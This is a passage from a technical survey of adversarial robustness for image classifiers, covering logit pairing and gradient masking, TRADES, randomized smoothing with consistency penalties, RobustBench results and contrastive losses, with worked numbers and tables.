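Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with each method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They then attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset, first using PGD with the usual settings and then with more and larger steps and many random starting points. The strongest attack used 10,000 starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two, which is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

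| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Usual PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | The same with adversarial pairing | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, half the images perturbed | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
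| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy on clean images with adversarial pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Cross-entropy on clean images with adversarial pairing | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training, all images perturbed | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | The same with adversarial pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the usual PGD attack but worse under the strongest attack.

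Adversarial pairing is harder to judge, but none of its gains here are close to the sevenfold improvement originally claimed. The gain on CIFAR-10, from 7.3% to 10.7%, amounts to 34 images out of 1,000 and is probably real. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain in the last two rows is only two images, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Pairing helped more there when only half the training images were perturbed, raising accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all the training images were perturbed, it lowered accuracy on MNIST from 88.0% to 85.7%. The accuracy of a published pairing network that Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

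### Gradient masking in the loss surface

To see why the usual attack failed, Mosbach and colleagues plotted how the cross-entropy loss changed as they moved individual test images along two random directions in pixel space. For networks trained with clean pairing or squeezing, the loss often had many separate peaks. PGD can stop at a low peak where the network still predicts the correct label, even though there is a much higher peak elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

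This is another form of gradient masking. The gradient is nonzero here, unlike in the scaled cat example, but it points an attack in the wrong direction.

Changing the attack settings in two stages separated the two effects that kept PGD from finding adversarial examples. On MNIST, raising the step size from 2.55 to 50 levels and the number of steps from 40 to 200 cut the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%. A large step can cross a dip in the loss that would trap a small one. Going from one starting point to 10,000 then cut accuracy to 5.0%. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single run will nearly always miss it, but the chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is only about 0.005%. Mosbach and colleagues found this pattern for some images, where a few runs reached a high loss and most stopped far below it.

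Carlini and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks as a check, since they should almost always do worse than PGD. Mosbach and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates a direction from the network's outputs at nearby points. It reduced the squeezed MNIST network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under the usual PGD, which is the warning sign the check looks for. But SPSA also beat the usual PGD against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table, where the only problem was that PGD had taken too few steps. The 54.1% is also still far above the true figure, because a method that estimates local slopes can get stuck on local peaks too.

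The plots are not proof by themselves either. The MNIST network trained with adversarial pairing and clean cross-entropy had a small peak in the loss at the original image, which should mislead an attack, but it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack.

### How much of the effect comes from smaller logits

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked how much of the gain from adversarial pairing comes from making logits similar and how much from making them small. Expanding the squared distance shows both parts:

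$$\|z-\tilde z\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,z\cdot\tilde z + \|\tilde z\|^2.$$

For the logits (10, 0) and (3, 0), the squared distance is $100-60+9=49$. Only the middle term depends on both images. The first and last terms are logit squeezing, one for the original and one for the copy.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that pairing roughly halved the variance of the logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing to adversarial training without pairing gave slightly more than half as much improvement under ten-step PGD as pairing did. Adding squeezing to pairing made the network worse, as one would expect if pairing already shrinks the logits enough.

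Similarity could therefore account for up to half of the improvement, but the improvement depends on which attack is used. The next table includes label smoothing, which also keeps logits small. It trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below one and to share the rest among the other classes.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
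| Label smoothing on clean images | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |

Pairing keeps its lead of about three points through 1,000 steps of PGD but loses most of it under SPSA, where the remaining 0.7 points amount to seven images. Summers and Dinneen conclude that pairing probably causes some gradient masking that even a long PGD run does not detect, and that a real gain remains. Their data are stronger evidence for the masking than for the gain. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 paper on another logit penalty, notes that squeezing, label smoothing and related methods have drawn the same criticism.

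### Close on the tested pairs, far apart elsewhere

A one-dimensional example shows how an attack can miss the worst perturbation. Let $f$ be the gap between the correct logit and the other one, let the training point be $x=1$, and allow the attacker to move it by up to 0.05. Suppose $f$ is 10 at $x=1$, dips to 9 at 0.99, returns to 10 at 0.98, then falls to −10 at 0.97 and stays there for smaller $x$. An attack that starts just below 1 and takes steps of 0.001 moves to the dip at 0.99 and stops. The training program records a pair with outputs 10 and 9, whose squared distance is 1. The worst pair within the allowed range has outputs 10 and −10, whose squared distance is 400, and a single step of 0.03 would have found it.

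Training on the first pair can flatten the small dip in the output where the attack stopped and leave the larger drop unchanged. It can even favor a new dip that stops the attack sooner. A similarity objective limits the change in output over the whole budget only if the search during training finds a pair whose outputs differ nearly as much as those of the worst pair.

AutoAttack results for adversarial pairing are consistent with this. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial pairing with adversarial training at 8/255 on three datasets, including the 100-class CIFAR-100.

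| Data and network | Adversarial training | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 46.33% | 46.13% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 47.78% | 49.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.85% | 23.57% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 23.99% | 24.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 43.02% | 45.67% |

In the first row, pairing was two points ahead under 20-step PGD, but this lead disappeared under AutoAttack. On SVHN and the larger CIFAR-10 network, pairing kept a gain of two to three points under AutoAttack, but had lower clean accuracy. TRADES, a related penalty on probabilities, did better than pairing in all five comparisons.

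Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the reward for small logits. They divided each logit vector by its length before comparing the two, so (10, 0) and (3, 0) counted as identical, and gave more weight to images that the network classified with low confidence. They combined this with a method that averages the network's parameters during training. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack accuracy was 48.35% with averaging alone, 52.35% with ordinary pairing added and 53.83% with the normalised version instead. On CIFAR-100, ordinary pairing lowered accuracy from 29.47% to 28.94%, while the normalised version raised it to 30.07%. Pairing can thus add real robustness to a strong training method, but the gain varies with the dataset. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also compares only the directions of the clean and perturbed logits,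 using cosine similarity.

Dai and colleagues instead changed how the perturbed copy is chosen. Their penalty uses the copy whose logits are furthest from the original's. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two different attacks is bounded by the largest logit distances that the two attacks can cause, plus a term for sampling error. A network trained against one attack should therefore also resist others better.

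On CIFAR-10, this penalty barely changed accuracy under the ℓ2 attack used in training (69.7% without it and 69.8% with it, measured with AutoAttack). Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 48.2% against StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image and was not used in training. The 48.2% figure comes from a single attack with 20 steps. The proof concerns the true maximum, but training searched for it with one gradient step, so the large gain still needs to be tested with many steps and many starting points.

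## Smoothness penalties that hold up under strong attack

Several of the most robust image classifiers are trained with a penalty that resembles adversarial logit pairing but compares probabilities instead of logits. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives this method, called TRADES, by splitting a network's errors under attack into two parts.

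### Natural error and boundary error

The robust error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong somewhere within the perturbation budget. Some of these inputs are already wrong before any attack, and their share is the natural error. The network classifies the rest correctly, but they lie within the budget of a decision boundary, and their share is the boundary error:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

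The AutoAttack results imply that the network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of at least 43.10%, so most of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly without the attack.

Reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. (The stripes touch, unlike the CIFAR-10 classes that Yang and colleagues measured, so photographs need not force this choice.)

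Training can't minimise these shares directly, because they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace each with a smooth upper bound. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the predicted class. If $x$ contributes to the boundary error, then some $x'$ within the budget has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so $f(x)f(x')\le 0$. The function $\phi(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a})$ is at least 1 whenever $a\le 0$. Hence, for any positive $\lambda$,

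$$R_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side compares two outputs of the network and doesn't contain the label. Ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image controls the natural error. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. However, training only approximates the maximum and drops one of the functions in the full theorem.

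For more than two classes, the method compares the full vectors of predicted probabilities, $p(x)$ and $p(x')$. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the comparison as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The training problem is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

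The weight $\beta$, written $1/\lambda$ in the original notation, controls how much clean accuracy training can give up for smoothness. Zhang and colleagues allow the two distributions to appear in either order in the penalty.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.031, one update works as follows:

1. Run a batch of original images through the network and record the predicted probabilities.
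2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001. The divergence is zero at the original image, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too and the search could not start without the noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the copy's pixels, move each value by 0.007 in the direction that raises it, and project the copy back into the budget. Repeat this ten times.
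4. Compute cross-entropy on the original image and its label, and the divergence between the predictions for the original and the copy.
5. Change the network's parameters to lower the first number plus $\beta$ times the second.

In TRADES, the search for an altered copy of the image raises the same quantity that the update lowers. Adversarial logit pairing chooses the copy that raises the cross-entropy for the correct label, but penalises the distance between the logits. The two searches can go in opposite directions. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, the pairing search favours copies to which the network gives an even lower probability of "dog". The TRADES search may find a copy that the network correctly classifies as a dog, and the penalty then discourages the difference between the two outputs. Only the cross-entropy term pushes the prediction for the original image towards "dog".

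Comparing probabilities also changes which pairs matter. The table gives both penalties for three pairs of logits in a two-class problem, with the correct class first.

| Original logits | Perturbed logits | Class changes | Squared logit distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (3, 0) | No | 49 | 0.048 |
| (5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | No | 12.25 | 0.171 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Yes | 4 | 0.462 |

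Squared distance is largest for the safest pair and smallest for the pair where the attack succeeds, while the divergence ranks the pairs in the opposite order. Halving all the logits in the first pair gives the second and more than triples the divergence. TRADES therefore gives less reward for shrinking the logits, which made logit pairing look stronger than it was. Some reward remains, because a constant function has zero divergence.

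### TRADES under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes at low penalty weights. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 adds one point of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by two points. The trade-off is much milder on MNIST, where the same increase from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

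The main result used a larger network, a Wide ResNet, with a weight of 6. Its accuracy was 84.92% on clean inputs and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, and fell only to 56.43% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 47.04% accuracy under the 20-step attack, and stability training scored 0.15% in the same comparison. A TRADES network also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

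Croce and Hein later tested the published network with AutoAttack and found that it still classified 53.08% of images correctly. That is a drop of 3.35 points, much smaller than the collapse of the logit-pairing networks, and TRADES still led the Mądry network by nine points. The individual attacks also show no obvious sign of gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack left 59.43% of images correctly classified, while the two PGD-based attacks left 55.28% and 53.10%. Without gradient masking, the gradient-free attack is expected to be the weaker one.

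The nine points don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the networks also differed in how long and how carefully they were trained. Croce and Hein's table includes a 2020 network by Rice and colleagues, who used ordinary adversarial training but stopped before the network overfitted. Its accuracy was 53.42% under AutoAttack and 85.34% on clean images, both slightly higher than the TRADES network's. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) also reports that TRADES can be unstable and can give inflated robustness estimates, so each new TRADES network needs its own strong test.

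### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it works for any network, however large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of it, runs each copy through $f$, and returns the most common prediction.

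Suppose $f$ gives class $A$ on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half. Then $g$ returns $A$ for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. This length $R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma=0.5$, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. (A slightly sharper formula also uses the share of the second most common class.)

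The proof looks for the worst possible $f$. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that give $A$ on a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one that loses $A$ fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the share after the move is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and a starting share of 90%, a move of 0.3 can reduce the share to 75%, and a move of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where $A$ may lose its majority. For any other $f$ with the same starting share, $A$ keeps at least as large a share after the same move. The argument does not depend on the network's gradients or loss surface, or on running an attack, so a weak attack cannot make the certificate look stronger than it is.

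This is consistent with the earlier finding that resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to an attacker, because the classifier must tolerate random changes much larger than the deliberate ones it is protected against. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}$, about 28, but the certified radius is only 0.64 when 90% of the noisy copies agree.

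The share $p_A$ has to be estimated, usually by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and taking a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If all 100,000 copies agree, that bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.81\sigma$. The guarantee applies only to $g$, which needs many network runs for each prediction, and only to perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

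### Penalising disagreement under noise

The formula shows what training should aim for: $f$ should give the same correct answer on as many noisy copies as possible. Cohen and colleagues trained $f$ with cross-entropy on noisy images, which scores each copy separately. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, added a penalty for disagreement among the copies. With noise $\delta$ and $\bar p(x)$ for the average prediction over the noise, their loss is

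$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[-\log p_y(x+\delta) \;-\; \lambda\sum_j \bar p_j(x)\log p_j(x+\delta)\Big].$$

In practice, the average covers only two noisy copies of each image. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other, the average is 0.7, and the second term pulls both predictions towards 0.7.

The second term equals the KL divergence from the average prediction to each individual one, plus the entropy of the average, which is high when the average prediction is undecided. The entropy part matters because two copies that both give (0.5, 0.5) have zero divergence but are useless for classification. Jeong and Shin also tried the divergence alone and a squared difference. Both enlarged the certified radius on MNIST, but with a large weight they often pushed the predictions close to uniform, and neither did better than the full version.

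The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma=0.5$. Misclassified images count as zero in the average certified radius. The last three columns give the share of test images classified correctly and certified at each radius.

| Training | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| With the penalty, $\lambda=10$ | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% |
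| With the penalty, $\lambda=20$ | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

With $\lambda=10$, the penalty raised the average radius by 38% and lowered accuracy at radius 0 by less than one point. At the lower noise level of 0.25, it raised certified accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 42.2% to 57.6%, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 76.6% to 75.9%.

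The gain depends on which pairs the loss compares. Stability training also penalises differences under Gaussian noise, but it matches each noisy copy to the clean image and fits the label only on the clean image. It gave no better an average radius than training on noisy images alone. Jeong and Shin attribute this to training $f$ to do well on both clean and noisy images, although $g$ uses $f$ only on noisy ones.

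SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to an approximation of $g$. It reached almost the same average radius as the consistency penalty, but training took 23.1 hours, compared with 8.7 for the penalty and 4.6 for noisy images alone. The penalty takes longer than noisy images alone partly because it uses a second noisy copy of each image. The second copy probably doesn't explain the penalty's gain by itself, because going from two copies to eight made little difference on MNIST.

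On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty increased the average radius from 0.733 to 0.809 and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 41%. It lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 57% to 54%. SmoothAdv had a slightly larger average radius, 0.825. These figures come from 500 test images, so a difference of four percentage points is only 20 images.

If the weight $\lambda$ is too large, training again produces a constant function. With $\lambda=40$ on MNIST, the classifier often gave every input the largest possible radius even when its accuracy had fallen to chance. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly classified images.

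### Where robust classification stands

Certified accuracy is still well below the accuracy the best networks achieve against attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench collection with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy relative to an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The last column uses only exact architecture matches.

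| Test | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Mean accuracy cost | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy, so even the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images. The loss of clean accuracy is larger on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. About half of the architecture matches substitute a related network, which mainly affects the CIFAR-100 figure.

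Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set all four records in *MeanSparse* without a new training loss. They took networks that others had trained and changed how these process an image. For each channel of intermediate values, the method computes the mean and spread over the training set, then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself. This removes small variations around the mean, including those an attacker has added, and leaves larger ones in place. On CIFAR-10 it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

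The extra 1.57 points warrant some caution. The replaced values have a gradient of zero, which can hinder an attack. The zero gradients are also why Amini and colleagues apply the step only after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts the unmodified network first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, possibly because a stronger test has lowered the MeanSparse figure.

### How much the penalty contributes

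Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 73.71% network with the TRADES loss and a weight of 5, following the recipe of Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists Wang and colleagues' own network fifth on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100. The network by Cui and colleagues, listed ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100, uses a modified KL loss. Several leading networks were therefore trained with a penalty on differences between clean and perturbed predictions.

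The smoothness penalty cannot explain most of the progress since 2019, however, because the original TRADES network was already trained with it. That network reached 53.08% robust accuracy after 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 5 million images. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues is much larger and was trained on 500 million images, most of them made by image generators. Its training also used label smoothing and averaged the parameters over time. Its robust accuracy is more than twenty points higher, with almost the same loss function.

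Bartoldson and colleagues measured some of these factors separately. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. Better synthetic images also lowered the loss under attack at every level of compute. All the networks in these comparisons trained with TRADES, so the study shows what data and size add to the penalty but not the effect of removing it.

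A fair test of that question would keep the perturbed copies but score them against the label instead of the original's prediction. Deleting the penalty from TRADES would also remove the perturbed images, which appear nowhere else in the loss, leaving ordinary training and almost no robustness. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison close to the fair test in 2019, using an earlier method that adds cross-entropy on perturbed copies to cross-entropy on clean ones. That method reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for TRADES. The network by Rice and colleagues suggests that careful adversarial training closes most or all of this gap. Adding further similarity terms on the representations has so far helped little on CIFAR-10. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024)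 reports a gain of 0.7 points over TRADES under the same attack with a ResNet-18.

Closing the remaining gap by adding data and compute would take an impractical amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their networks and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, about where they put human accuracy on the attacked images. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods, even with unlimited training images, would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ operations for their best network.

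## Contrastive losses and what they give on ordinary image pairs

TRADES and the consistency penalty compare a network's predictions on different versions of one image, and they rely on cross-entropy to keep the classes apart. Contrastive losses do both jobs in the representation space by pulling positive pairs together and pushing negative pairs apart. Researchers developed them to learn useful representations, not to resist attacks, and usually build the pairs from ordinary photographs and random augmentations. Still, they seem a natural way to supply the comparison between inputs that cross-entropy lacks.

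### Margin and triplet losses

Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, trained a function to place inputs with many dimensions on a map with few, so that similar inputs land close together. They counted images as similar if they were near neighbours in pixel space. If $D$ is the distance between the two representations in a pair, the loss is

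$$\tfrac12 D^2 \;\text{ for a positive pair}, \qquad \tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2 \;\text{ for a negative pair}.$$

With a margin $m$ of 1, two representations at distance 0.6 have a loss of 0.18 as a positive pair and 0.08 as a negative pair. A negative pair at distance 1 or more has zero loss, so training stops pushing it apart. Without negative pairs, giving every image the same representation (collapse) would bring the loss to zero.

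The triplet loss compares two distances instead of setting a target for each. It takes an anchor image, a positive for it and a negative for it, with representations $a$, $p$ and $n$:

$$\max\big(0,\;\|a-p\|^2-\|a-n\|^2+m\big).$$

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative. The loss is 0.1. Moving the negative out to 0.7 reduces the loss to zero without bringing the positive any closer.

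Many triplets reach zero loss early and then have no effect on training. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, note that triplet training nearly always needs a search for hard negatives, which are images of other classes that lie close to the anchor. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, found that how training examples are selected matters as much as which loss is used. But these searches choose among existing photographs and do not look for a pixel change that would separate an altered copy of an image from the original.

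### InfoNCE and SimCLR

SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an encoder without labels. It works as follows:

1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two random augmentations of each, which gives $2N$ pictures.
2. Run every picture through the encoder, then run the representation through a small projection network. Scale the result to length one and call it $z$.
3. For each picture $i$, treat the other copy of the same photograph, $j$, as the positive, and the remaining $2N-2$ pictures as negatives.
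4. Lower the InfoNCE loss,

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

averaged over all the pictures.

5. After training, discard the projection network, freeze the encoder, and train a linear classifier on the representations with labels and cross-entropy.

InfoNCE is a softmax cross-entropy for the task of picking an image's copy out of the batch. The vectors have length one, so each dot product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The network therefore can't lower the loss by scaling up its outputs, as it can with logits. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss.

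If the positive has cosine $s^+$ and all $M$ negatives have cosine $s^-$, the loss simplifies to

$$\log\big(1+M\,e^{(s^--s^+)/\tau}\big).$$

The table gives its value at a temperature of 0.1 with the negatives at cosine 0.1.

| Cosine of the positive pair | Two negatives | A thousand negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (26 degrees apart) | 0.0007 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (60 degrees apart) | 0.036 | 2.96 |

With two negatives, the loss is almost zero for a copy that lies 60 degrees from its original, because the copy is still much closer to the original than either negative is. The loss for the same pair is about eighty times as large with a thousand negatives. This is one reason contrastive training uses large batches. Khosla and colleagues used batches of up to 6,144 images.

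The loss depends only on the difference between the cosines. Moving the thousand negatives from cosine 0.1 to −0.3 would bring it back down from 2.96 to 0.29, even with the positive pair still 60 degrees apart. This can't happen for every image in a large batch at once, since the average cosine among many vectors cannot fall much below zero. InfoNCE thus rewards a network for keeping two copies of an image closer to each other than to the other pictures in the batch, but sets no fixed limit on how far a representation may move when the image changes.

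### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020) showed what the loss rewards over a whole dataset. As the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\cdot z^+\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}\Big],$$

where $z^+$ belongs to another augmentation of the same image and $z'$ belongs to an unrelated image $x'$. The first part measures alignment and is lowest when the two copies of every image get the same representation. The second part measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length one.

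A constant encoder has perfect alignment and the worst possible uniformity. Its InfoNCE loss with a thousand negatives is $\log 1001$, about 6.91. Perfectly aligned copies spread evenly over a sphere in 128 dimensions would have a loss of about 0.065 at the same temperature. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite dataset, so the result does not determine exactly where a trained encoder will put its images.

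### Using labels to choose the pairs

In SimCLR, two photographs of different dogs form a negative pair. Khosla and colleagues used labels to avoid this. They list adversarial examples among the known drawbacks of cross-entropy, citing Nar and colleagues among others, and offer a loss in which every picture $p$ with the anchor's label counts as a positive:

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

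Here $P(i)$ is the set of those positives, including the anchor's own copy. The loss above reached 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while a version with the average inside the logarithm reached 67.4%.

To see how different these losses are, we can calculate them for a picture of a dog as the anchor, with its copy at cosine 0.9 and a thousand other pictures. A hundred of those are also dogs, and the nine hundred from other classes are at cosine 0.1. The temperature is again 0.1.

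| Position of the other hundred dogs | InfoNCE | Supervised contrastive | Average inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine 0.9, in a tight cluster | 4.62 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Cosine 0.1, spread out like the rest | 0.29 | 8.21 | 4.87 |

InfoNCE strongly favours scattering the dogs, while the supervised loss strongly favours gathering them. With the average inside the logarithm, one close positive is nearly enough, so the loss hardly distinguishes the two arrangements. (Khosla and colleagues explain the low accuracy of that version through its gradient, which weights the positives less evenly.)

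### The same ideal arrangement as cross-entropy

Graf and colleagues proved that the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum exactly when all training images of a class have the same representation and the class points form a regular simplex centred on the origin. The points of a regular simplex are all the same distance from one another, as in two opposite points, an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class points is $-1/(K-1)$, so with ten classes any two are about 96 degrees apart. The theorem assumes equally many images per class, a representation with at least $K-1$ dimensions, and an encoder flexible enough to put each training image anywhere.

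They proved nearly the same result for cross-entropy. If the length of the representations is capped and the last layer's weights are capped or penalized, the loss is lowest when each class's representations sit at one vertex of a regular simplex and its weights point at that vertex. Both losses therefore have the same best arrangement of the training images, so under these assumptions supervised contrastive training cannot improve on cross-entropy by arranging the training set better in the end.

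Both theorems treat the representations of the training images as points that can move freely, so they do not restrict what the encoder does on other inputs. In the one-dimensional task with training points at −1 and +1, two very different encoders can reach the minimum of the supervised contrastive loss. Both map inputs to a circle and place −1 at 180 degrees and +1 at 0 degrees, which is the simplex for two classes. One turns evenly as $x$ goes from −1 to 1, so the predicted class changes at $x=0$. The other stays at 180 degrees until $x=0.98$ and makes the whole turn in the last 0.02, so the predicted class changes at $x=0.99$.

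Augmentation would expose the abrupt encoder in this example. If training shifted the plus point at random by up to 0.05 either way, about 40% of the shifted copies would land on the wrong side of 0.99. But a photograph can vary in thousands of directions rather than one, and crops and colour changes cover very few of them.

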